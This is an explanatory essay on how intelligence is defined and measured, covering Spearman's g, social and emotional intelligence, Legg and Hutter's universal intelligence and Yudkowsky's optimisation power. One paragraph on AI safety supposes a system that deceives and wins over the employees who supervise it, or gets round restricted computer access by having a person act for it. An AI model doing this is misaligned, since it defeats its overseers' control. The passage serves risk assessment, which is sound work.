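# Intelligence as the capacity to optimise an environment toward goals, and whether emotional and social skill count as general intelligence

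## What is in dispute when people define intelligence

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Psychologists mostly study it by comparing people's scores on mental tests. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) need a definition that also fits machines, and many define a system as intelligent to the extent that it can achieve its goals across many kinds of environment. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter expressed this idea as a formula that adds up success over all computable environments, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring how improbable an equally good outcome would be without the system's efforts. People disagree about whether and how skill with other people (reading feelings, winning trust, persuading) belongs in a general measure of intelligence.

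One dispute is whether a single measure of intelligence should cover both social and technical skill. A negotiator who gets a union and a factory's owners to sign a contract before a strike begins, and an engineer who designs a bridge that carries heavy lorries, both have to think hard to achieve their goals. If intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals, it seems that one measure should score them both. But ordinary IQ tests don't require anyone to calm an angry room, and many people would call the negotiator charming or shrewd before they called her intelligent.

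The definition by goals needs three terms. An agent is a system that acts, its environment is the world that responds to its actions, and its goals are the outcomes by which we judge its success. The engineer's environment is mostly steel, wind, river and budget, whereas the negotiator's is mostly other agents, who have their own goals and may change their behaviour because of what they think she intends.

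Success in one environment is weak evidence of intelligence. The bacterium *E. coli* swims straight for longer when it senses rising glucose and tumbles more when it senses a fall, so it tends to end up where the food is. This skill is domain-specific, meaning that it does not transfer to other kinds of task as a general skill would. Having the negotiator and the engineer swap jobs, with a fair amount of time to learn, could show which kind of skill they have. If the engineer fails to prevent a strike and the negotiator fails to design a sound bridge, their earlier success came from skills specific to their trades. If both cope, it came from something more general. Most people would expect a result somewhere in between.

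### Two senses of "general intelligence"

The phrase "general intelligence" has two meanings, and writers slip from one to the other. The first is a system's capacity to do well at many different tasks. A single machine could have this capacity even if no other machine or person existed. The second is the g factor, a statistical summary of the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. The g factor describes differences between people, so calculating it requires scores from a population.

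The British psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the statistical sense of intelligence in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects seemed unrelated. Here are the correlations among four of his six measures, where 1 would mean that two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 that they have no linear relation.

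| | Classics | French | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | | | |
| French | .83 | – | | |
| Mathematics | .70 | .67 | – | |
| Music | .63 | .57 | .51 | – |
| Loading on g | .96 | .88 | .75 | .65 |

Every correlation in the table is positive. Suppose that one hidden quantity, called g, affects all the scores, but some subjects more than others. A subject's loading is its correlation with g. If nothing else connects the subjects, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings. For French and music, that product is .88 × .65 = .57, which matches the table. For classics and French it is .84, and the observed correlation is .83. Four loadings reproduce all six correlations to within about .02.

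In larger data sets, some pairs of tests correlated more strongly than a single common factor, g, could explain, so psychologists had to add narrower factors alongside it. The finding that scores on different tests correlate positively has held up extremely well.

The arithmetic cannot identify a mechanism. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, Spearman had trouble defining what g measured or how it worked, though he thought it tapped a kind of "mental energy". His contemporary Godfrey Thomson accepted the data but suggested that the mind might have a great many small independent units, with each test drawing on a sample of them. Two tests would then correlate because their samples overlap, with no single energy involved.

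*A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) added a third possibility, mutualism, in which abilities help one another develop. For example, a child with a good memory learns words faster, and those words then make other things easier to remember. The paper's model produces positive correlations among all the abilities from such interactions alone, without a g process.

Mutualism holds that abilities strengthen one another as children grow, which suggests that the general factor should get stronger through childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with data on 5,200 people aged from two and a half to ninety. The general factor did strengthen until about age ten, but only weakly, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in how many subtests each age group took. The paper reports this as a failure to confirm mutualism, but notes important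 limitations in its method. One such result is not enough to favour the mental energy explanation.

Some psychologists complain that AI writers talk as if the g factor were a faculty inside the head, which engineers could build and then enlarge. The complaint seems largely right. If everyone on Earth got identical scores on every mental test, the scores would not vary between people, so there would be no correlations and no g factor, yet people could still build bridges and settle strikes. Saying that a future machine will have an IQ of 900 also means little, because an IQ score places a person relative to other people.

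The confusion also makes inferences from tests unreliable. Vocabulary tests load heavily on g because people with large vocabularies also tend to reason well, but a dictionary contains more words than anyone knows and cannot reason. Similarly, even if people who read emotions well also tend to reason well, a machine might have either ability without the other.

None of this counts against the capacity sense. A system might do well across a wide range of tasks, and we can ask whether it does without mentioning g.

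### Social and emotional intelligence

Social intelligence is skill at understanding other agents and acting effectively among them. The idea goes back to *Intelligence and Its Uses*, an article for *Harper's Monthly* in which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) argued that a person does not have a single amount of one kind of intelligence. For practical purposes, he thought three kinds were enough: mechanical intelligence for things, abstract intelligence for ideas and symbols, and social intelligence, the ability to understand and manage people and "to act wisely in human relations". The best mechanic in a factory might fail as a foreman because he lacked social intelligence. Thorndike expected skill to transfer within each kind, so that a successful politician would usually have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man. He also accepted that people who are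 good at one sort of problem are usually above average at others, though the correlation was "far from perfect".

Thorndike made a distinction that later writers often blur between dealing with people face to face, which he called social intelligence, and thinking about people in general, as a historian or sociologist does, which he classed as abstract intelligence. Because social intelligence involved live interaction, it was awkward to test. Thorndike imagined showing a child photographs and asking which lady was worried, but he doubted that pictures could stand in for real people. He thought a proper test would need live people to respond to, time to adapt, and the use of voice, face and gesture.

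The Association for Psychological Science's *History, Her Story* describes most of the research over the next forty years, up to the early 1960s, as a "largely mindless" search for correlates of one ill-conceived test from 1926. In 1960, the psychologist Lee Cronbach concluded that social intelligence remained undefined and unmeasured, and most researchers accepted his conclusion. Mayer and Salovey (1993), in *The Intelligence of Emotional Intelligence*, point out that Cronbach relied on a single study from 1937, which had found no proof of a unitary social trait but had not ruled one out.

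The phrase "emotional intelligence" dates from the 1960s, but most research on it follows Salovey and Mayer's *Emotional intelligence* (1990). They defined it as the ability to track one's own and other people's feelings, tell those feelings apart, and use the information to decide what to think and do. They later split it into four abilities: perceiving emotions, using them to help thought, understanding them, and managing them.

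Mayer, Salovey and Caruso (2008), in *Emotional intelligence*, give an example of ability emotional intelligence, which researchers measure by setting tasks and scoring the answers. A young man visits a friend who is unconscious after a car accident and sees the worry in the family's faces. His own fear and guilty relief give him a burst of energy, which he uses to find out how they are. He works out that their shock mixes surprise and sadness. Then he steadies himself, asks the parents how they are holding up, and offers to help.

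Most people met the term through the journalist Daniel Goleman's 1995 bestseller, also called *Emotional Intelligence*. Goleman began with the 1990 model and added persistence, zeal, self-control and good character generally. He wrote that emotional intelligence could be as powerful as IQ and sometimes more powerful, and in 1998 he credited it with nearly 90% of the difference between star and average performers at work. Mayer and colleagues say they never made such claims and argued against them. Goleman later wrote that people who thought emotional intelligence predicted huge proportions of success had misread his 1995 book.

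A separate line of research studies trait emotional intelligence, a set of self-reported emotional dispositions closely related to personality. Petrides and Mavroveli (2018), in *Theory and Applications of Trait Emotional Intelligence*, say it concerns people's beliefs about their emotions. Their questionnaire covers fifteen facets, including optimism, assertiveness and self-esteem. They think the ability version is a mistake because emotional experience is subjective, so a test of it cannot have properly correct answers. Defenders of the ability version reply that people are poor judges of their own abilities, so a questionnaire cannot measure an intelligence. Petrides and Mavroveli themselves hold that such questionnaires measure something generally unrelated to cognitive ability. Trait emotional intelligence is therefore a poor candidate for a part of general intelligence, and the serious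 candidates are the ability version and social intelligence.

### Three questions that get run together

People who argue about whether social skill "counts" are usually arguing about at least one of these:

1. Is social skill an intelligence at all?
2. Is it distinct from general ability?
3. Should it add to a general score?

The psychologist Sandra Scarr doubted that social skill is an intelligence at all. She thought that calling every human virtue an intelligence did justice neither to the virtues nor to intelligence research. In her view, getting along with people takes extraversion, self-confidence, low anxiety and social perceptiveness, which may all correlate with intelligence but are not intelligence themselves. Mayer and Salovey partly agree. They say that extraversion is a preference for behaving in a certain way, but that knowing what another person feels is a mental ability and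 so can qualify as an intelligence. That seems a sensible distinction for psychologists to draw.

A definition of intelligence based on goals does not make this distinction. Low anxiety may help the negotiator get her contract, just as her grasp of the accounts does.

Someone can accept that reading people takes intelligence but deny that it takes a separate ability, since it may be ordinary reasoning applied to feelings and motives. Mayer and Salovey admit that social intelligence is hard to distinguish from general ability, because a good deal of social strategy depends on abstract reasoning. They mention an item from a standard adult IQ test in which the test-taker has to say what to do with a stamped, addressed letter found lying about. Psychologists count it as a measure of verbal intelligence, yet answering it takes social knowledge and even some morality. Mayer and Salovey hoped emotional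 intelligence would be easier to distinguish from general ability because its subject matter is narrower.

An ability can also be partly separate from general intelligence (g). The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, eight to fifteen broad abilities such as visual-spatial processing below it, and more specific skills at the bottom. Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016), in *The ability model of emotional intelligence*, place emotional intelligence among the broad abilities, which would make it partly distinct from g and partly an expression of it. Whether it belongs there is an empirical question that depends on test scores.

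Whether social skill should add to a general score depends on what the score is for, so correlations alone cannot settle the question. If the score estimates g, a social test belongs in it only to the extent that the test loads on g. If the score is an average over the kinds of problem people face, which is roughly what Thorndike thought we mean when we call someone intelligent, it should include social problems, and someone has to choose their weight. If the score measures success at goals, social skill counts wherever that success depends on other agents, even if social skill turns out to be the same ability as general reasoning. One can therefore consistently hold that social skill is not a separate ability but that a general measure must include it, or that it is a real intelligence that should be scored separately.

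The definition matters in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because it determines which capabilities a forecast or risk assessment covers. Suppose a forecaster predicts that machines will match human general intelligence within ten years. If that means reasoning and mathematics, the prediction could come true with a machine that cannot persuade anyone. If it includes social skill, the machine would also have to persuade and deceive about as well as people can. A developer who tests a system only on code and science will not find out whether it can win over the employees who supervise it. Combining all abilities into one score can also mislead, because a system that is brilliant at engineering but has no social skill might score the same as one that is brilliant at manipulation but cannot code. Restricting access to computers is a reasonable precaution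 against the first system, but it does much less against the second, which can ask a person to use a computer for it.

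## Legg and Hutter's measure of success across all environments

IQ scores don't help us compare a chess program with a dog. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition that would put people, animals, robots and chatbots on one absolute scale. They began by looking for common ground in what psychologists had already written.

Legg and Hutter quote ten definitions of intelligence. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, described a faculty of judgement that helps people adapt to circumstances. W. F. Dearborn called intelligence the capacity to learn or to profit by experience. David Wechsler, whose tests psychologists still use, included dealing effectively with the environment in his definition. Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill at getting what you want out of life within your own society, whether that is good grades or a career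 in basketball.

All of these describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. They repeatedly mention success or profit, and success implies a goal. They also stress learning and adapting, which implies that the individual does not fully know its situation in advance and has to cope with a range of possibilities. Legg and Hutter combine these features in their working definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had already used the same wording in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), which drew it from six definitions.

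Legg and Hutter picked these ten for sharing a perspective, which makes the agreement a little less impressive. Other psychologists defined intelligence differently. Lewis Terman called it the ability to carry on abstract thinking, but Legg and Hutter reply that this leaves abstract thinking undefined. A statement signed by 52 experts lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter agree that these help, but they regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities and think other abilities, including some that humans lack, could produce the same effect.

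Legg and Hutter also say that an agent's culture is part of its environment, so an intelligent agent may have to get on in a society.

### The formula, term by term

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't specify how the agent works inside, so the agent can be a program or a human pressing keys.

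Legg and Hutter use reward to represent the agent's goal, much as trainers give a dog treats for the right behaviour because they can't explain what they want. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it, such as winning at chess or solving a puzzle. To test the negotiator from the previous section, one would write an environment that gives a reward when the other side signs.

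Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins each round and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so always guessing "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round and always guessing "two" earns 25. If the coins strongly favour heads, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and switch to "two".

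The value V is the total reward that an agent can expect to collect in an environment. Which of two agents collects more can depend on how long they run. Suppose that one agent earns 0.9 in every round from the start, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds the first has 900 and the second has 936. Researchers usually handle this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, but each rate gives a different measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. How much speed matters then depends on when each environment offers its rewards, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

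Legg and Hutter define the "wide range of environments" as all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Coin tosses qualify because a program can easily calculate the odds, even though nobody can predict the outcomes. The physical universe may well qualify too, since no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that no uniform probability distribution exists even over the whole numbers. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, and they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints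 it. A long random string almost always has a high K, because no program can do much better than spell it out. The weight of an environment is 2 to the power of −K, so every extra bit in its shortest program halves the weight. The whole formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also reward this. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. An agent that assumes the simple pattern will sometimes be wrong, but the environments in which it is right have more weight.

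One objection to giving simpler environments more weight is that Occam's razor favours simple answers, whereas the environments are the test questions. Long programs can pose harder questions than short ones, so perhaps they should count for more. Legg and Hutter argue that the agent doesn't know which environment it is in and has to guess, so the environments are also its possible answers. They add that complexity is different from difficulty. A very complex environment could still give the full reward whatever the agent did.

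### Why Deep Blue scores below a simple learner

IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. Deep Blue's value is very high in the chess environment, but that environment has only a small weight, and its value is low in all the others.

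Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a basic learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten, this agent takes the action that has brought the best reward after the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but its total exceeds Deep Blue's because almost every environment contains some regularity that it can exploit, and the simplest of those environments have the largest weights.

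Better learners score higher still. In one environment, an agent earns reward only by alternating between "up" and "down". The basic learner fails because its table doesn't include its previous action, but an agent with a slightly longer memory succeeds. In another, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from its random moves, while one that adds up the next two rewards will learn to climb.

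Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that definitions of this type are too broad, because tardigrades survive freezing and jumping spiders vary their hunting to suit their prey, yet most people think these animals have little intelligence. Chen also argues that such definitions overemphasise reactions to the present and neglect planning. Both criticisms have some force against the looser idea of intelligence as adaptation, which Chen discusses together with Legg and Hutter's definition, but much less against Legg and Hutter's formula. Surviving a freeze doesn't help a tardigrade learn to alternate two actions for reward, so it should score low for the same reason that Deep Blue does. The slide example also shows that planning raises an agent's score.

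AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K). It updates these weights as it receives observations, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general.

AIXI would not necessarily be good at any particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

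### How much weight is left for social skill

To see how the weights work, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 8 bits. Two are puzzles, and the third contains another agent whose cooperation earns the reward. Agent A is decent at the puzzles but bad with other agents, while Agent B is bad at the puzzles but performs perfectly in the social environment.

| | K | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
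|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Longer puzzle | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Social environment | 8 | 1/256 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.182** | **0.035** |
| **Plain average** | | | **0.4** | **0.4** |

The two agents tie with equal weights, but with Legg and Hutter's weights A scores about five times as much as B. B's perfect social performance adds only 0.004 to its total. If A also performed perfectly in the social environment, its score would rise by less than 2%. B would match A only if the social environment had a weight of 1/6, which corresponds to a complexity of about 2.6 bits.

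Eight bits is also far too low an estimate. A program that simulated a factory owner, including the owner's temper and finances, would need far more than a hundred bits, which is about twelve characters of text. Even at a hundred bits, the environment would have a weight of less than one in a million trillion trillion.

Some social environments are simple, though. An opponent that copies your last move needs only a few lines of code, and the reward an agent earns by learning to cooperate with it contributes to the agent's score. Social skill could also raise the score indirectly, if whatever makes the agent good at reading people also makes it good at puzzles. Skill with people therefore counts toward universal intelligence, but only as one domain among infinitely many, and it counts for less in more complex social environments.

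### The reply on emotion

Some people complain that the definition leaves out consciousness, emotion, creativity or the soul. Legg and Hutter reply that these things are relevant only to the extent that they measurably affect performance in some well-defined environment. They expect creativity, suitably defined, to have a significant effect, and say that emotions may too. They don't deny that things without a measurable effect exist.

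Suppose the negotiator notices that the factory owner is frightened rather than angry, and offers him a private meeting. If the meeting gets the contract signed, she earns reward for what her perception helped her achieve. Her sympathy earns nothing by itself, but it can help her earn reward if it makes her more perceptive. A program that detected the fear in his voice, felt nothing and made the same offer would get the same score.

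Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses convincingly by looking up every response in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter reply that if such a machine really could succeed across a huge range of environments, they wouldn't mind how it did so. This will dissatisfy anyone who thinks emotional intelligence includes actually caring about people. But a person can value care for its own sake without considering it part of the ability to achieve goals.

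The reply also means that a critic cannot exclude emotional skill just because it involves feelings, since only its effect on an agent's reward matters. How much it changes the total score depends on how the environments are weighted.

### Can anyone use a measure that nobody can compute?

Because K is not computable, neither is an agent's universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition and a test serve different purposes. They compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If we defined randomness as passing some fixed set of tests, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. They think it is better to keep the strong definition and improve the tests.

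Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that having a definition of intelligence does not mean anyone can use it to evaluate intelligence. Chen similarly argues that nobody can list every combination of environment and task, so any actual test will use a sample, and the sample will differ from the world in ways that bias the result.

Schaul and colleagues also object that two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one of them would need so much computing time that in practice it would never act. Legg and Hutter left resources out deliberately. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Whether to divide success by resources is also a question for Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power. François Chollet, another AI researcher, criticises universal intelligence for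 leaving out how efficiently a system learns new skills.

Schaul and colleagues propose a practical substitute that replaces K with a computable quantity, the length of an environment's description plus the logarithm of its running time. They draw the environments from games and give each agent a limited time budget, within which it can practise for as long as it likes before choosing to start the scored part. These changes make the measure usable but narrower, as Schaul and colleagues acknowledge.

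### Which machine measures simplicity?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to fix a reference machine, which is roughly a choice of programming language, before K is defined. Switching from one universal machine to another raises K by at most the length of a translator, because you can always add one to the front of your programs. That length is fixed, so it hardly seems to matter for long programs.

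The choice of language matters more once K is in an exponent, because a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Suppose a new language has a built-in command for "a person who wants something", so that the social environment in the table now has a complexity of 2 and the easy puzzle has a complexity of 8. Agent A's total falls to 0.059 and agent B's rises to 0.257. By this measure, B is now more than four times as intelligent as A, although neither agent's behaviour has changed.

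Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine. They suggested using only simple machines, and expected that the choice among these would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that without such a restriction, there are universal machines on which AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. It also shows that for any computable way of behaving, however stupid it looks, there are machines on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. For example, the shortest program in some language might describe a world that rewards an agent for always pressing the left button and never rewards it again once it presses the right one. An agent that can only press left would then be rated highly intelligent.

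This also makes AIXI's top score less impressive. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the choice of weights an explicit part of the definition, and proves that an agent has maximal intelligence exactly when it acts optimally under those same weights. AIXI gets the top score because it uses the same assumptions as the measure about which environments are likely. If its assumptions differ from the measure's, it may do terribly.

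The remaining defence is that sensible people would easily spot a rigged language and choose a natural one, which seems reasonable in practice. But Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that there was no elegant way to identify a natural machine, and the 2015 paper still discusses the search for one. A language in which people have short descriptions also doesn't look rigged to someone who lives among people.

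A different objection comes from the No Free Lunch theorem, which states, roughly, that all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. If every continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is equally likely, guessing 10 is no better than guessing 58. Some critics concluded that no agent could be more universally intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because it weights environments unequally. This answers the objection correctly, but the measure can then rank agents only because it gives some environments more weight than others, and those weights vary with the reference machine.

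### What happened when researchers built a test

Legg and Veness (2011) tried the idea out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Their reference machine used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, plus a command they added for random numbers. They generated programs at random and used each one as an environment. This procedure produces short programs more often than long ones, so it gives simple environments more weight without calculating K. They threw out programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round. They ran each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

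Six types of agent took the test. One acted at random, and one tracked only the average reward of each action. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method of estimating the reward each action leads to in each situation. The last was MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that a real computer can run. When the agents had 100,000 rounds in each environment, they finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI fell from first place because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order. Giving MC-AIXI more computation to plan each action consistently raised its score.

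Legg and Veness then varied the number of symbols on the machine's tape and a few other details, and the results stayed much the same. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Legg and Veness describe it as a single data point on the choice of reference machine, and minor changes to one simple language cannot show what would happen with a very different one. The researchers could also predict how the agents would rank, so the experiment showed that the measure behaves sensibly in easy cases but did not test whether it could settle a disputed ranking.

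The test had little to do with social interaction. Almost 40% of the usable programs were no more than ten symbols long. Many programs of thirty symbols already seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness, but an environment can be incomprehensible without containing other agents.

Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, call Legg and Hutter's measure entirely theoretical and consider random sampling impractical at larger scales because it rarely produces a complex environment. Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, their own score gives an agent more credit for doing comparably well in a more complex domain. It also accounts for similarity between a benchmark's tests, to avoid bias from tests that largely overlap. So far they have tried it on simple domains, leaving richer ones to future work.

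Pereyda and Holder define a domain's complexity by how large an agent's strategy must be to do well there, whereas Legg and Hutter use the length of the environment's description. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, also explored weighting tasks by the complexity of an acceptable strategy. A factory owner is very complicated to describe, but if a few compliments reliably persuade him to sign a contract, getting his signature is an easy task by this standard. Social skill would therefore earn extra credit only where succeeding with people takes a complex strategy. That condition seems right, though someone would have to find out how often it holds.

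### Putting other minds into the environments

In a 2011 experiment that Legg and Veness discuss, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a simple Q-learning program the same test. Its environments were networks of three, six or nine states, in which rewards and punishments moved along a fixed random path. The people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had the kind of simple random structure that suits algorithms better than humans. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people would score very highly, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses.

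Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) argue in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* that the usual weighting in tests like these leaves out the conditions in which intelligence evolved. Some computable environments contain other agents, but on most reference machines the probability of drawing one is almost zero. Adding realistic three-dimensional physics would not be enough, because Mars has that too. They say that using the usual weights might be like defining intelligence for agents that live on Mars. One could instead conclude from such tests that people are less generally intelligent than they think.

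Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, go further and claim that Legg and Hutter's framework excludes environments populated by other intelligent agents. They argue that nobody can determine such agents' responses in advance without knowing their goals, which may take shape only during the interaction. A negotiation can go like this, with each side discovering what it wants as the talks proceed. But an environment in the formula can respond to everything the agent has done so far, and Schaul and colleagues explicitly include an adversary's reactions in it. The framework can handle the other side's changing goals as long as a program could generate them. The formula does exclude environments in which the perfect agent, AIXI, would face its equal, because AIXI is not computable and an environment containing it generally isn't either.

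The low weight is therefore a more serious problem than exclusion, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues respond to it with a Darwin-Wallace distribution. The first step is to choose an environment with room for several agents, with simpler environments more likely to be chosen, as before. The next is to fill it with agents chosen in the same way. They all have the same possible observations and actions, so they differ only in behaviour.

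The environment then runs, and after every step each agent has some chance of dying. If R is the agent's average reward so far, on a scale from −1 to 1, the suggested chance is δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are constants. With δ at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, an agent with an average of 1 has a 1% chance of dying at each step, an agent with an average of 0 has a 26% chance, and an agent with an average of −1 has a 51% chance. New agents replace those that die, with no reproduction, inheritance or mutation. From time to time a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay, which puts agents that have merely specialised in the old one at a disadvantage.

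Over successive steps, the population tends to fill with agents that do well in one another's company. The probability of a populated environment is the probability of the empty environment multiplied by the probability of each of its agents after a given number of steps. In an intelligence measure weighted by these probabilities, coping with other capable agents counts for much more. The measure becomes more social as the number of agents and steps increases.

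Hernández-Orallo and colleagues admit that their proposal leads to infinitely many definitions, because someone has to choose the number of agents, the number of steps and the chances of death and replacement. Nobody can compute the measure exactly. For practical use, they suggest building up the population in stages. Researchers would put a first group of agents together, keep those that did best, and test the next group among them. No agent would need human language, and the test could keep getting harder after the agents had overtaken people.

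This partly meets Thorndike's view that a test of social intelligence needs a live person to respond to. In *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) describe the wider aim as a test that works for humans, animals, machines and hybrids, and becomes more reliable the longer it runs. The group later experimented with agents that compete and cooperate. However, skill in dealing with artificial agents may not transfer to people, so an agent that outwits every program in its population could still fail to understand why a person has stopped returning its calls.

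The argument from evolution also has a gap. Even if human intelligence developed because our ancestors had to deal with one another, it doesn't follow that a measure of intelligence should consist mostly of social problems. Hands may have evolved for gripping branches, but we wouldn't test a surgeon's dexterity that way. A better reason to include other agents is that many of the systems we want to measure will have to deal with them.

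That reason also applies to the choice of reference machine. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that, in theory, a machine could exist on which the ordinary simplicity weights roughly match a Darwin-Wallace distribution, so deciding how social the test should be amounts to choosing a machine. Legg and Veness think that if researchers use a complex reference machine, it should resemble the real world, so that the probability of each challenge reflects how often it actually comes up. People would then have a large weight in the test for a system that talks to customers and a small weight in the test for one that points a telescope. Tailoring the weights to the job would make the scores more useful, but it would give up the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter set out to find.

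## Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power

Legg and Hutter's total depends on how an agent does in every computable environment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a measure that can start from a single result. It measures how unlikely a result at least that good would have been by chance.

Yudkowsky described the idea in *Optimization*, a blog post from September 2008, with the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no other arrangement of them would be a vehicle. Most of the arrangements that do run would be worse than the Corolla, for instance because the parts of the air conditioner are jumbled. Better cars are possible, but the designers still had to find an arrangement within a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

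To measure this, you list the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's preferences. You count the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved, including that one, and divide by the total number of outcomes. Then you take the negative base-two logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Yudkowsky measures optimisation power in bits. Each extra bit means the target is half the size, so twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million possible outcomes.

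Suppose the engineer from the first section has 1,024 possible bridge designs, each equally likely to be picked at random, and she chooses the fourth best. Counting hers, four designs are at least that good, which is 1/256 of the total. Since 2⁸ is 256, her choice represents 8 bits of optimisation power.

| Rank achieved out of 1,024 | Share at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
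| 4th | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| 512th | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1,024th | 1 | 0 bits |

Suppose the negotiator faces 1,024 possible contracts, all equally likely if nobody steers the talks, and she persuades the factory owner to sign the one she ranks fourth. She also gets 8 bits. The owner's complexity gives his environment a tiny weight in Legg and Hutter's formula, but it doesn't affect Yudkowsky's measure, so skill with people counts in full wherever it changes the outcome.

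The score depends on whose preferences you use. If the owner ranks the contracts in the opposite order, the negotiator's contract is his 1,021st choice and scores about 0.004 bits by his preferences. An observer therefore needs some way to know what an agent wants, because after any 30 coin flips you could claim that some mind wanted exactly that sequence.

Yudkowsky argues in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that a claim about a mind's goals and power has to let you describe later events more briefly. Saying that a coin wants to land heads is no improvement on saying that it always lands heads. A chess computer is different, because you can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, the negotiator's colleagues may expect her to come back with a good contract without knowing what she will say.

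Yudkowsky considers a high score strong evidence that something was optimising. But one commenter pointed out that if you know any optimiser would have managed at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence that no optimiser was present, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 attempts.

### From optimisation power to intelligence

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so a high score in bits is not enough. The optimiser must also be efficient and able to work across domains.

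The word "efficient" means that natural selection doesn't count as intelligent, or at least ranks very low. Evolution produced the butterfly, which no engineer can do, and it works across very different domains. But it tests designs by trying them on living creatures, whereas an engineer can rule out a whole class of designs with one calculation. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky estimates that evolution has so far had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, and says that human engineers given the same time and number of experiments would produce overwhelmingly better designs.

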